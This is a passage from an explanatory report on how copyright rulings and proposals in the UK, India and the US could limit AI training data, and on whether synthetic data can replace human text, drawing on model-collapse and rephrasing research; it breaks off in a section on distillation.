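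**The United Kingdom** exempts data mining from copyright only for non-commercial research. In *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, the photo agency Getty sued the developer of the image generator Stable Diffusion. During the trial, Getty dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. It argued instead that offering the model in the country amounted to importing an infringing copy. The High Court rejected this argument in November 2025 because the model did not store Getty's pictures. Getty won only a limited trademark claim over outputs that bore its watermarks, and later received permission to appeal the copyright ruling.

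*Getty* is the best evidence so far for the displacement forecast, because the ruling lets a developer train abroad on British works and then sell the model in Britain, provided that the model contains no copies. The Munich court ruled differently partly because the evidence was different. OpenAI's models had produced the lyrics on request, while Getty accepted that Stable Diffusion did not store its images.

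The British government proposed an EU-style exception with an opt-out in December 2024. Musicians, writers and publishers objected strongly, and ministers later dropped it as their preferred option without settling on another.

**India** may go furthest towards universal payment. In December 2025 a government committee proposed a mandatory licence that would let developers train on any work they had lawfully accessed, and owners could not refuse. Developers would pay a share of the revenue from their commercial models to a single body, which would distribute it to owners. Some of Sag's doubts about dividing a small sum among millions of people would apply here too, but the licence would spare developers the cost of finding each owner.

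### What a court can order

A ruling that training infringes copyright doesn't by itself tell developers what to do next. That depends on the remedy.

US copyright owners who registered their works in time can choose statutory damages instead of proving their losses. A court awards between $750 and $30,000 for each work, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. The number of copies makes no difference, so training ten models on one book still leads to one award. The news publishers suing OpenAI want damages for each article. If all 10.8 million of their works qualified, the totals would be:

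| Amount per work | Total for 10.8 million works |
|---|---|
| $750 (ordinary minimum) | $8.1 billion |
| $3,100 (about the *Bartz* figure) | $33.5 billion |
| $30,000 (ordinary maximum) | $324 billion |
| $150,000 (maximum if wilful) | $1.62 trillion |

A court is unlikely to award the last two sums. OpenAI can dispute which works its models trained on, whether the owners registered them in time, and how to count them. The statute treats all parts of a compilation as one work. If Stein counted each newspaper issue as one work, and an average issue held 200 articles, the 10.8 million articles would count as 54,000 works. The minimum would then be about $40 million, a minor expense for OpenAI.

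The same arithmetic explains why Anthropic settled. It faced between $360 million and $72 billion in damages over 480,000 books. In a separate case, Law360's *Music Publishers Fight To Keep $3B Anthropic IP Case Alive* put the publishers' claim at $3 billion, which equals $150,000 for each of 20,000 songs. A judge later dismissed claims over more than 20,000 songs but allowed the publishers to try again, according to Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*.

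The registration requirement affects the choice between human and synthetic text because book publishers often register their works, while bloggers and forum users hardly ever do. The owner of an unregistered work must usually prove a loss, which for one blog post may be a fraction of a cent. So even under a broad ruling, most of developers' financial risk would come from using books, journalism and music rather than the ordinary web pages that supply most pretraining text. Developers can also find and pay the owners of those professional works most easily.

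After finding infringement, a US judge decides whether to grant an injunction, which is an order to stop. The judge considers whether money would be enough, whether an order would cause more hardship than it prevented, and how it would affect the public. A judge could therefore order OpenAI to block certain outputs, or to pay for continued use, and leave ChatGPT running. Because hundreds of millions of people use such products, a judge is unlikely to begin with a shutdown.

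Destruction is the most drastic remedy. US courts can order it for infringing copies and for the equipment used to make them. The New York Times asked in its original complaint for the destruction of models and training sets that incorporate its work. To have a model destroyed, a copyright owner would probably have to show that it contains copies or is used to make them. The Munich court's reasoning would support that argument, unlike the High Court's. In 2024, the US judge in *Andersen v. Stability AI* let artists proceed on the theory that an image model holds "compressed copies" of their work, without deciding whether it does.

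Regulators have forced companies to delete models before. In 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission made the photo app company Everalbum delete facial recognition algorithms it had developed from users' pictures. That was a consumer protection case about a small company, and a court would find it much harder to justify deleting a model that other businesses depend on.

### Four possible outcomes

The rulings and proposals suggest four possible rules. The first three are alternatives for future training, and the fourth could be combined with any of them.

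**The lawful-copy rule (outcome A)** allows training only on copies that the developer obtained lawfully. *Bartz* and the EU's treatment of works whose owners have not opted out both suggest this outcome. Developers could still buy books and crawl open websites, but they could no longer use pirate libraries. They might also have to stop bypassing paywalls and other technical barriers. Mills describes an October 2026 suit in which Canadian news publishers accused Anthropic of doing this.

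**The competing-use rule (outcome B)** requires a licence where the model competes with the source or where a licensing market exists. *Ross* is the main authority for it, and Chhabria's remarks about dilution also support it. Developers would need a licence to train on news archives, textbooks, reference works and song lyrics, but not on most forum threads and personal pages.

The boundary would be hard to find and would probably move. Whether a model competes with a source depends on what customers do with the model, which a developer can't fully know when training starts. Whether a licensing market exists depends partly on how many deals developers sign. If judges accept market dilution for every kind of writing, the rule comes close to requiring a licence for everything.

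Under **the general licence rule (outcome C)**, developers would need a licence or have to make a statutory payment for nearly all protected works used in future training. India's proposal is the clearest example. In the United States, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill in July 2025 that would let people sue companies that train on their copyrighted works without express consent. The EU would come close to this outcome if nearly every copyright owner opted out.

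The Indian and American versions would affect the use of synthetic data very differently. A consent rule removes any text whose owner refuses or can't be found, so the developer must replace it or go without, while a payment rule leaves all the text available. If a developer owed, say, 2% of its revenue for training on any protected text at all, using half as much of that text would save it nothing. It would have no new reason to generate a substitute unless it could give up protected text completely.

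**The existing-model rule (outcome D)** extends the remedies to models already trained, through destruction, an injunction or heavy damages. *GEMA* and the "compressed copies" theory give it some support. Depending on the order, a developer might have to withdraw a model from sale, retrain it, or stop using it even internally. Damages alone would not stop a company that could afford them from using the old model to write training data for a new one.

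### How likely each outcome is

Lawyers have published few forecasts, and those seldom include probabilities. Morrison Foerster's *AI trends for 2026 copyright litigation*, published in early 2026, described an emerging consensus among judges that training a general-purpose model is highly transformative, but sharp disagreement on other issues. It said final answers were unlikely in 2026. The firm represents OpenAI and was writing before the Third Circuit decided *Ross*, though its caution about timing has held up well. Cleary Gottlieb, which has represented Meta, expects in *The Open Questions in U.S. Generative AI Copyright Litigation* that the cases will depend on whether models promote new expression or substitute for the works they trained on.

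The timing of appeals limits any forecast. The appeal in *Ross* took about nineteen months from the trial judge's ruling. If Stein rules in early 2027 and an appeal takes as long, the appeals court in New York will decide in the second half of 2028, and the Supreme Court might take up the question after that. The parties could also settle, as they did in *Bartz*, and leave the question unanswered.

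For general-purpose language models in the United States at the end of 2028, reasonable odds are about 55% for the lawful-copy rule, 35% for the competing-use rule and 5% for the general licence rule. The other 5% covers looser rules, such as one that excuses pirated downloads if the developer uses them for training. These odds are judgements based on a handful of rulings, so a difference of five or ten points means little.

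The lawful-copy rule is the most likely outcome because both judges who have ruled on training language models found the training to be fair use on the evidence before them, and the Justice Department supports that result. The competing-use rule is almost as likely. The only appellate decision supports it, and the plaintiffs in *Kadrey* lost for a reason that better-prepared plaintiffs can avoid. A general licence rule would probably need an act of Congress, over the objections of an industry that the administration supports.

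The existing-model rule is even less likely, with perhaps a 10% chance that an order will force a frontier developer to withdraw or destroy a major model by the same date. Heavy damages are more likely. The odds are different abroad, since the EU already requires licences for works whose owners have opted out, and India could adopt mandatory payment whatever American judges decide.

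## Whether training on model output makes models worse

Generated text can replace human text only if it doesn't damage the models trained on it, and sometimes it does. Researchers have shown, in theory and in experiments, that quality falls with each generation if every model trains only on the output of the one before. Developers don't normally train that way, and keeping human text in the training data prevents most of the damage. The loss of rare knowledge is harder to prevent, and some copyright rules would make it worse.

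### How rare cases disappear

Rare facts can disappear when models train on other models' output, because each model writes only a limited sample of text. Suppose a corpus of a million documents contains exactly one about a Cornish tin mine. A perfect model of that corpus would write about the mine once in every million documents on average, but there is a 37% chance that any given million would never mention it. If the next model trains only on a million documents that omit the mine, it can't learn about it, and neither can later models trained only on its output.

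Common subjects survive because they turn up thousands of times. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) found that how long a word lasts in a chain like this is roughly proportional to how often it occurs in the original corpus. By the paper's formula, a word that occurs once has about a 16% chance of surviving ten generations, a word that occurs ten times has an 82% chance, and one that occurs a hundred times is almost certain to survive.

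### The same loss in a bell curve

The standard mathematical example replaces text with numbers drawn from a Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve. Two quantities describe the curve: its mean μ and its variance σ², which measures how spread out the numbers are. Each generation draws *n* numbers from the current curve and fits a new curve to them by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the mean and variance that make the sample most probable:

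x̄ = (1/*n*) Σ *x*ᵢ  and  σ̂² = (1/*n*) Σ (*x*ᵢ − x̄)²

The fitted variance is slightly too small on average, because the mean of a sample always sits closer to the sampled numbers than the true mean does. Its expected value is

E[σ̂²] = (1 − 1/*n*) σ²

The next generation draws from this narrower curve, so the shrinkage compounds. After *k* generations the expected variance is (1 − 1/*n*)ᵏ σ². With *n* = 100, each generation loses 1% of the variance, so about 37% remains after 100 generations. With a million numbers per generation, 99.99% would remain.

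The average understates how much variance a typical run loses. Chance also pushes the variance up or down at every step, and a few runs that end up very wide raise the average. In the median run with *n* = 100, only about 13% of the variance is left after 100 generations. Dividing by *n* − 1 instead of *n* removes the bias and keeps the average variance at 100%, but the median still falls to about 36%.

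*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) uses this corrected version and proves that the variance still eventually shrinks to zero while the mean drifts away from the true mean. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues for looking at single runs, since a developer trains one chain of models and never sees the average of thousands.

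### The experiment that caused the alarm

Shumailov and colleagues published their paper in *Nature* in July 2024. Its experiment on language models did more than the theorem to spread the idea of collapse. They fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small pretrained model from Meta, on real Wikipedia articles. This lowered its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, from 115 to 34.

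The researchers then had the model read each 64-token block of the training set and write the next 64 tokens, producing an artificial dataset as large as the original. They trained the next model on that dataset and repeated the process for each new generation. In one version they kept none of the original articles after the first generation, and perplexity worsened by 20 to 28 points, according to the paper. By the ninth generation, a model given a passage about medieval church towers continued it with a list of jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails.

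In the other version, each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original articles, and performance got only slightly worse. This result received much less attention than the jackrabbit example, but it matters more for copyright because few of the proposed rules would leave a developer with less than a tenth of its human text.

The researchers' method of generating text probably also sped up the decline. They used beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation and so leaves out unusual text. When they penalised repetition to test whether it was causing the decline, perplexity doubled.

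### Keeping the human text

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, 2024) objected that developers don't throw away their old data when they train a new model. The researchers trained language models of 9 million to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories, and had each model write a new set of the same size. When the new stories replaced the old ones, each generation predicted the original stories worse than the one before. When the researchers added the new stories to all the earlier ones, later generations did as well as the first or better.

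A larger dataset wasn't the whole explanation. The researchers also tried replacing the old stories with a growing amount of purely synthetic text, and the models still got worse, only more slowly. (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories in the first place, so the "real" data here was original but not human.)

Gerstgrasser and colleagues explained the difference with linear regression, where a model learns to predict a number from *d* inputs. Each generation fits *T* examples whose labels contain random noise of variance σ², then produces labels for the next. After *n* generations the test error is

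- with replacement: *C* × *n*
- with accumulation: *C* × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²), which never exceeds *C* × π²/6

where *C* = σ²*d*/(*T* − *d* − 1) is the error of the first model. After ten generations, replacement has multiplied the error by 10 and accumulation by about 1.55. However long the process continues, accumulation can't take it past 1.65. This is because the tenth batch of synthetic data makes up only a tenth of everything collected so far, so its noise adds only a hundredth as much to the squared error.

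A limit on the error is not enough reason to use synthetic data. In this linear model, synthetic examples never help, and after ten generations of them the error is 55% higher than with the original data alone. The researchers also tested accumulation on a model that generates pictures of faces. Its error kept rising slowly, and although the faces still varied in major ways such as gender, they lost details such as glasses and accessories.

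These experiments used a fixed stock of original data, whereas developers normally also collect new human text, which they often can't tell from the machine-written text around it. In *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, Turgeman and Tirer (2026) analysed this situation for the bell curve and proved that if every new batch contains some fixed share of real data, however small, the estimates eventually converge on the true values. With no new real data, the expected squared error in the mean never vanishes, but it never exceeds twice its starting value.

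"Eventually" can be a very long time, though. Once the dataset is large, their formula gives the amount of data needed to halve the squared error:

| Synthetic share of each new batch | Growth in total data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|
| Below 50% | 2 times |
| 75% | 4 times |
| 90% | 32 times |
| 99% | About a million billion times |
| 100% | The error never vanishes |

Synthetic data barely slows learning until it makes up half of the training data. Beyond that point, learning slows sharply unless the developer can pick out the real samples. Turgeman and Tirer found a similar pattern when they trained an image generator on small photographs. These exact numbers don't carry over to language models, but they help explain how researchers can disagree about whether a small share of human data is enough. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026), for example, puts the amount of human data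 needed higher than earlier work implied.

### Whether synthetic data stops further progress

A model trained on model output could stop improving even if it never collapses. Developers rely on scaling laws, which are regular patterns in how a model's error falls as its size and training data grow. More text helps partly because a bigger corpus contains rarer things. If a model's output leaves out everything rarer than some threshold, another trillion tokens of it won't contain those things either, and the error of a model trained on it stops falling.

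Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) developed this idea into a theory in *A Tale of Tails* and tested it on arithmetic and on text from Llama 2. They found several kinds of decay, including models that unlearned skills. As *SynthSentry* (2026) describes the theory, training on model output cuts off the rare end of the distribution instead of thinning the whole distribution evenly.

Most of the same researchers went further later that year. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, showed that as little as 1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. In the simplest version of their regression model, the test error is approximately

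σ²*d*/*n* + *p*²*c*²

Here *n* is the number of training examples, *p* is the synthetic share, and *c*² measures how far the synthetic data departs from the real data. More data shrinks the first term but not the second, so the error can never fall below *p*²*c*².

The height of the floor depends on the share of synthetic data. At a 1% share, it is one ten-thousandth of *c*², and a developer might never get close enough to notice it. At 50%, it is a quarter of *c*², which could be serious. Better synthetic data also lowers the floor. When the researchers trained small GPT-2 models on a mixture of original and generated children's stories, moderate amounts of synthetic text slowed improvement, and the researchers expected it to plateau eventually.

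The formula also counts every departure from the real data as an error. This makes sense if the goal is to imitate a typical web page, but a developer generating mathematics solutions wants them to be correct, and may prefer that they differ from what people post online.

### What people mean by collapse

*Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) identifies eight definitions of model collapse across 28 papers. Some researchers mean any increase in error compared with training on real data, while others mean error that grows without limit. Other definitions include a loss of variety, the disappearance of rare cases, a change in scaling laws, and the appearance of things that were never in the real data.

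These differences lead people to draw opposite conclusions from the same graph. In a 2023 study of an image generator, the error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The study described this as collapse because the error had risen. Gerstgrasser and colleagues thought the same result showed that accumulating data avoids collapse, because the error had stopped rising.

Neither definition makes quite the right comparison for the legal question. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) defines collapse as doing significantly worse than a model trained on the same amount of natural data. But a developer that has lost a third of its text to a court ruling can't have the same amount of natural data, so it has to choose between training on the remaining text alone and adding synthetic text to it. Synthetic text could be worth adding even if it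 is worse than the missing human text.

Schaeffer and colleagues think the popular fear of collapse is mostly mistaken, because the most frightening results come from experiments in which researchers delete all the real data after each generation. Schaeffer also helped lead the work on accumulation, so their review isn't neutral. They add that even under those conditions, total collapse would be extremely slow. In a simple model, the number of generations before only one item remains is proportional to the dataset's size times a measure of its variety. With a quadrillion tokens of public text, people could train trillions of models before noticing the start of total collapse.

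That calculation is reassuring only about total collapse. The tin mine can disappear in the first generation, long before anyone notices a problem with the average document. Schaeffer and colleagues accept this, and forecast that average error won't rise catastrophically but that models will lose some rare data. They don't know how much or how quickly.

### Evidence from larger models

The models in most collapse experiments are tiny by current standards. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues at Meta, 2025) reports a much larger test, with more than 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters, trained on up to 200 billion tokens of web pages and synthetic text in different mixtures. A 7-billion-parameter model wrote the synthetic text, some by rephrasing web pages and some by composing textbook chapters from outlines.

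Kang and colleagues found no sign that rephrased text would degrade models at foreseeable scales. But models trained only on generated textbooks did notably worse than models trained on ordinary web pages, and mixtures containing textbooks showed some of the patterns that collapse theory predicts. Models trained on one third textbooks began to outperform those trained on plain web text after about 20 billion tokens, while models trained on two thirds textbooks remained worse. The difference between rephrased text and textbooks makes sense if the source document protects against collapse, because a rephrasing model gets a new human document every time, while a textbook generator relies much more on its own memory.

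The study covers only one round of synthetic training, so it can't show whether errors build up over several. Commercial practice now provides some evidence, because the largest K2-Horizon model is competitive despite training heavily on synthetic text, some of it written by models that may themselves have learned from other models' output. This couldn't have happened if a small amount of synthetic text ruined every later model. But the model's success doesn't show what rare facts it would have known if it had trained on more human text.

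A model can even benefit from its own unfiltered writing. In *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From*, Alemohammad, Chen and colleagues (2026) had small models generate text without a prompt, then trained them on about 5 million tokens of it. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-0.5B improved at reasoning, mathematics and code, although one of the mathematics gains soon faded. A small Llama model made only modest gains on comprehension tests and got worse at code. Qwen also learned more from its own text than from that of larger, more capable models. The researchers think this kind of training brings out abilities a model already has. If so, it can't supply knowledge the model never acquired.

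The study also found, in tests on another family of models, that self-training cut verbatim recall of training passages by more than 95% without reducing general ability. That reduction is useful to a developer facing an infringement claim, although the loss of rare facts is not.

### Checking the output

Developers often filter a model's output before training on it, a step that the collapse theories mostly leave out. Suppose a model solves 70% of a set of problems correctly, and a verifier accepts 95% of the correct solutions and 10% of the wrong ones. Out of every 1,000 attempts, the verifier accepts 665 correct solutions and 30 wrong ones, so about 96% of the training data is correct. The next model learns from better work than its teacher typically produces, so errors don't have to accumulate.

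Training on verified output works because the verifier adds information from outside the model. A proof checker, for example, applies the rules of logic correctly even when the model doesn't. Most factual writing has no equivalent check, and a second language model used as a judge may share the first one's mistakes.

Verification also can't restore information missing from the models' output. A verifier can reject a false statement about the tin mine, but it has nothing to check if no model mentions the mine. Strict filtering may even reduce variety, which is one reason the K2 Team kept so many unchecked solutions.

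A developer can check that rephrased text preserves the content of the original. In *RePro*, Yu and Xiong (2026) trained small models to rephrase web pages, rewarding them for improving a page's quality while keeping its meaning, structure and approximate length. In a sample of 30,000 pages, the rephrased versions preserved about 95% of the key points. The method cut omissions by up to 92% compared with simply prompting a model to rephrase.

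That is a large improvement, but the losses add up if the process repeats. If each rewriting lost 5% of the remaining original points, ten rewritings in a row would leave about 60%. Developers can avoid this by always rewriting from the original page. To do so, they need to keep the page, both to rephrase it and to check the result, and a copyright rule may prohibit that.

Another possible remedy is to generate text with several models, since they may not all forget the same things. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) states this conclusion in its title. Contracts that forbid developers to train on their rivals' outputs would make this remedy harder to use.

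### What each legal rule would leave in the mix

The law can determine whether developers are allowed to keep their human text, although researchers treat accumulation as the developers' choice. The four possible outcomes differ greatly in whether developers could keep that text.

The lawful-copy rule leaves almost all human text in the mix, so model collapse is not a serious obstacle under it.

Under the competing-use rule, developers would keep a large and growing stock of human text, so average quality would probably hold up. But the news archives and reference works they would have to license are often the only sources for a particular fact. A local newspaper may have published the only account of why a council closed a bridge. If the developer can't license that newspaper, no amount of synthetic text based on the remaining data will supply the reason. An older model trained on the newspaper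 could generate text containing the reason, but it would probably reproduce a fact that appeared once in its training data much less reliably than one that appeared a thousand times.

A general licence rule that requires consent comes closest to the conditions that worry researchers. Suppose a developer that used to train on 15 trillion tokens of human text can find only 2 trillion that are openly licensed or available at an acceptable price. If it generates the other 13 trillion, synthetic text makes up 87% of the total, well past the halfway point in Turgeman and Tirer's analysis. Collapse still wouldn't be inevitable, because the 2 trillion human tokens would stay in the mix. The developer could also train every new model on the output of the same old model, built before the rule took effect, instead of on the output of the previous one. Rare facts would then have to survive only one round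 of sampling. But the old model would lack information about events after its training, so the developer would still need new human text. A rule that required statutory payment instead of consent would avoid the problem.

The existing-model rule could produce the situation that Schaeffer and colleagues call unrealistic. A court can make one developer delete its copies of works even though nobody will delete the whole internet, and the *Bartz* settlement required such deletion for pirated books. If a court ordered a developer to destroy its copies but not the model, the developer would still have the model's version of those works, without the originals to correct it. If the court also ordered the model destroyed, the developer would lose that version too.

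Minority languages are especially at risk. Shumailov et al. and Schaeffer et al. both warn that losing rare data may disproportionately harm marginalised groups, though the main language experiments used English text. Suppose a small language has 200 million tokens of text online, and two newspapers and a broadcaster own 150 million of them. A competing-use rule could remove three quarters of the training text, while English would lose the same kinds of text and still have trillions of tokens left. Synthetic text is also a weaker substitute in the small language, because a model that has read little of it will probably write it badly. On the other hand, a developer could solve most of the problem by licensing text from just three owners, if it thought serving the language's speakers was worth the cost.

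## How much human text synthetic data can replace

Keeping some human text in the training mix prevents most of the damage from model collapse. How much of the rest developers can replace depends on what they want a model to learn. Models can write good practice material for mathematics and programming, and they can rewrite a web page in almost any style, but they can't supply facts that neither they nor their sources contain. Developers have already replaced a lot of human text without legal pressure, so the effect of a copyright limit depends on how much more they could replace.

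### The supply of human text

Developers would probably run short of human text even without new legal limits. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated the stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% confidence interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They counted only text good enough for training and allowed for developers using the same text several times. They gave an 80% chance that developers would first be using the whole stock between 2026 and 2032.

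The date depends partly on how much text developers use for a model of a given size. A small model trained on a lot of text is cheaper to run than a large one trained on less, so companies with many customers "overtrain" their models. Epoch AI, the research institute that published the estimate, calculated that overtraining by a factor of five would use up the stock by 2027, and that overtraining by a factor of 100 would have used it up by 2025.

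These forecasts have been wrong before. In 2022 the same institute expected developers to use up high-quality text by 2024. It later raised its estimate of the stock fivefold because researchers had found that carefully filtered web pages could be better training material than books and scientific papers. It raised the estimate by a further factor of two to five because models can train on the same text repeatedly without much harm.

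Epoch AI has also become more optimistic about synthetic data. In 2024 it thought that synthetic data reliably helped only in fairly narrow areas such as mathematics and coding. Its September 2025 report *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, expected that human text might run short by 2030, but that training data as a whole would not necessarily do so, because developers can use computing power to generate data for reasoning.

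Both estimates count text regardless of who owns it, so a copyright rule would shrink the usable stock. The effect depends on how fast developers' needs are growing. *AI in 2030* reports that training datasets have recently grown by a factor of 2.7 a year. If that continued, losing half the stock would bring the shortage forward by only about eight months, and losing nine tenths would bring it forward by about two years and four months. Developers would then have generated much of their post-ruling synthetic data fairly soon even without the ruling.

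### How much developers already generate

Few developers publish the synthetic share of their training data. *Synthetic pretraining tracker* (2026), a public list of open-weight models last updated in February, has figures for only six of its 39 entries. Two of those are tiny models that trained entirely on synthetic text. The other four vary widely:

| Model | Training tokens | Synthetic tokens | Share |
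|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 15.6 trillion | None | 0% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano (NVIDIA) | 25 trillion | 2.5 trillion | 10% |
| Trinity Large (Arcee) | 17 trillion | 8 trillion | 47% |
| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | 10 trillion | 5.5 trillion | 55% |

When Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, it said it had used no text from other language models in pretraining. The Nemotron figure is probably too low, because it covers only text that NVIDIA added since the previous version. The Phi-4 figure includes rewritten web pages, which make up 15% of the model's training data.

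A developer with a blank on the list may still use synthetic data. DatologyAI's *Lessons from Scaling Synthetic Data for Trillion-scale Pretraining* names Kimi K2, Qwen 2.5, Grok and GPT-5 among the models whose developers have reported heavy use of rephrasing or real gains from it. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* reports that some people guess AI companies use around 20% of their computing power to generate data, which would amount to billions of dollars for each company.

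The tracker also suggests that datasets may no longer be growing by a factor of 2.7 a year. Alibaba trained its Qwen 3 models on 36 trillion tokens in 2025, while Zhipu AI used 28.5 trillion for GLM-5 in February 2026. If growth has slowed at the closed companies too, the natural shortage of human text is further away, and a legal limit would lead developers to generate more synthetic data years earlier than they otherwise would.

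### Rephrasing web pages

Rephrasing has the best evidence of any method for replacing ordinary web text. DatologyAI tested its own version, BeyondWeb, on models with 1 billion, 3 billion and 8 billion parameters. The smallest trained on 1 trillion tokens and the others on 180 billion. The largest averaged 63.7% on 14 benchmarks, compared with 56.6% for a model trained on RedPajama, a lightly filtered web collection. It matched the RedPajama model's final score after 23 billion tokens, or 7.7 times faster.

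This comparison overstates the benefit of rephrasing. DatologyAI rephrased pages it had already selected for quality, so some of the gain must come from choosing better pages. The lead was only 2.6 points over a model trained on 60% RedPajama and 40% rephrased text from NVIDIA, which NVIDIA had also produced from high-quality pages. DatologyAI sells data curation, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

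The company also tested what happens when a developer runs short of text. Training on a model's continuations of existing web pages did little better than repeating the pages. Synthetic text helped much more when it supplied something the web lacked.

At Meta, Kang and colleagues tested different mixtures of rephrased text and web pages. With large enough training budgets, models trained on one third rephrased text and two thirds web pages reached the same error five to ten times faster than models trained on web pages alone. Training only on rephrased text was no faster than training only on web pages. The best share of rephrased text settled at around 30%.

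Suppose a model needs 1 trillion tokens of web pages to reach a certain error. With a fivefold speed-up, it would need a mixture of 200 billion tokens, about 133 billion human and 67 billion rephrased. If each rephrased page is about as long as its source, the developer needs another 67 billion tokens of human text to rephrase, which brings the total to 200 billion, a fifth of the original amount. The reduction would be smaller for a developer that already filters its pages well, because Kang and colleagues compared their mixtures with unfiltered pages.

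Small models trained entirely on rephrased text did about as well as those trained on the original pages. This matters for copyright because a developer could keep the original wording out of its training data with little loss in performance, although it would still have to copy the pages to rephrase them. Kang and colleagues predict that larger models would do worse when trained on rephrased text alone than on web text.

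Another experiment more closely resembles the situation of a developer that has lost part of its human text. Yu and Xiong used a quality filter to select the best tenth of 72 billion tokens of web text. They trained one set of models four times on those 7.2 billion tokens. They trained another set twice on a mixture of the same text and 7.2 billion rephrased tokens, so both sets saw the same total. The mixture raised the average score on 22 tasks by 14.5% for a model with 400 million parameters and by 4.7% for one with 1.4 billion. With twice as much text and a model with 2.8 billion parameters, the gain was 3.7%.

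Yu and Xiong estimate that their method has the same effect as having two to three times as much good human text. But they rephrased pages from the whole pool, including the nine tenths that the filter had rejected in their original form. The method therefore needs many mediocre pages, and a rule against copying web pages would block access to those as well as the good ones.

### Growing a corpus from seed text

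Microsoft's Phi models raised hopes that developers might need very little human text. Phi-1.5, released in 2023, had 1.3 billion parameters and trained mostly on textbooks that another model had written, yet it matched the scores of much larger models. But the textbook format made the training data repetitive, and Microsoft brought back selected web pages in later versions. Kang and colleagues report that Phi-4's developers credited synthetic data with improving its reasoning, but acknowledged that it could weaken a model's factual knowledge and make it more likely to hallucinate.

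Pleias, a French AI company, returned to fully synthetic training in *It's All Training* and tried to avoid the repetition. It took passages totalling about 80 million tokens from 58,698 Wikipedia articles. One model wrote questions about each passage, with instructions that varied the difficulty, the language and the kind of person asking. Another model received the question, the passage and a similar passage from elsewhere in the collection, and wrote out its reasoning and an answer. A fifth of the examples called for a refusal, a correction or an uncertain answer, because a model trained only on confident answers learns to give them even to questions it can't answer.

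The resulting dataset, SYNTH, contains almost 80 billion tokens, about a thousand times as many as the passages. To test it, Pleias trained three otherwise identical models with 600 million parameters, one on SYNTH, one on English Wikipedia and one on educational PDFs. The two models trained on human text couldn't answer multiple-choice questions in a valid format, so Pleias gave them extra training in answering questions. The SYNTH model still scored 16 to 17 points higher on 22 multiple-choice tests and 11 to 14 points higher on eight open-ended ones.

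Part of that lead probably comes from practice, since SYNTH consists largely of questions and answers, while the extra training added only about 0.2% to the other models' computation. A comparison with Alibaba's Qwen3-0.6B, an ordinary commercial model of about the same size, is more informative. The SYNTH model trailed it by 4.7 points on multiple-choice tests and 0.7 points on open-ended ones, though Qwen trained on about 230 times as many tokens. The SYNTH model did as well or better on some tests, including one of truthfulness, but fell well behind on tests where broad knowledge of the web helps.

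Pleias indirectly used much more human writing than those 58,698 articles. It built its question-writing model from Google's Gemma, used a Qwen model for arithmetic, and took examples of reasoning and answers from a frontier model. All these models had learned from enormous amounts of other text. So the experiment shows that a developer with capable models and a small collection of articles can train a good small model, but not that the articles alone would be enough.

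Most copyright rules would let developers keep their existing models. If a court also ordered a developer to stop using those models, a method like this one would have no model to write the questions and produce the reasoning, and the articles alone would be of little use.

### Solutions that a program can check

Synthetic data works best in mathematics and code because a developer can often check an answer much more easily than a model can find it. *The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier* gives the example of fixing a reported problem in a software project. A model proposes a fix, and the developer runs the project's existing tests to see whether it breaks anything. The model can also write new tests for the reported problem, which is usually easier than solving it. According to the paper, this kind of data has become central to mid-training and post-training, and developers have started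 using it in pretraining.

Checking helps even with problems that a model usually gets wrong. Suppose it solves a hard problem in only 5% of its attempts. The chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − 0.95ᵏ

With 64 attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 96%. The developer keeps the successful solution and trains the next model on it. That model should solve similar problems more often, so the developer can move on to harder ones. The main cost is computing power, since the developer throws away most attempts.

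Developers can also create many variations of each problem, so the method needs very little human text. Pleias, for example, generated arithmetic exercises from about 3,000 templates by changing the numbers and recalculating the answers.

Researchers at Forethought, which studies the effects of advanced AI, argue in *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* that reinforcement learning can already produce better data than people can. They also point out that developers who want models to surpass people will eventually have no human examples to copy. For abilities beyond human level, a copyright limit would therefore not take away any examples that developers could otherwise have used.

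Verification has limits even in mathematics and code. If a model never solves a problem, more attempts give it nothing to learn from. Developers also tend to generate data for the types of question a model does badly on in benchmarks, so the model can become good at those questions without becoming equally useful to customers.

### What distillation saves

A developer that already has a good model can use it as a teacher to get more out of each page. With full access to the teacher, the developer can pull the student's probabilities towards the teacher's by reducing the distillation loss, which for each token in the text is

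*L*_distil = −τ² Σₐ *q*ₐ log *p*ₐ

Here *q*ₐ and *p*ₐ are the probabilities that the teacher and student give to token *a*. Raising the temperature τ makes both sets of probabilities more even, so unlikely tokens count for more.

Suppose a text begins "The council closed the" and the next word is "bridge". In ordinary training, the model learns only that "bridge" came next. If the teacher gives "bridge" a 60% chance and "road" 25%, the student also learns that "road" would have made sense. A developer can combine the two kinds of training:

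*L* = (1 − λ) *L*_ordinary + λ *L*_distil

Setting λ to 0 gives ordinary training and setting it to 1 gives pure distillation. (In practice, developers often add a small term that keeps training stable.)

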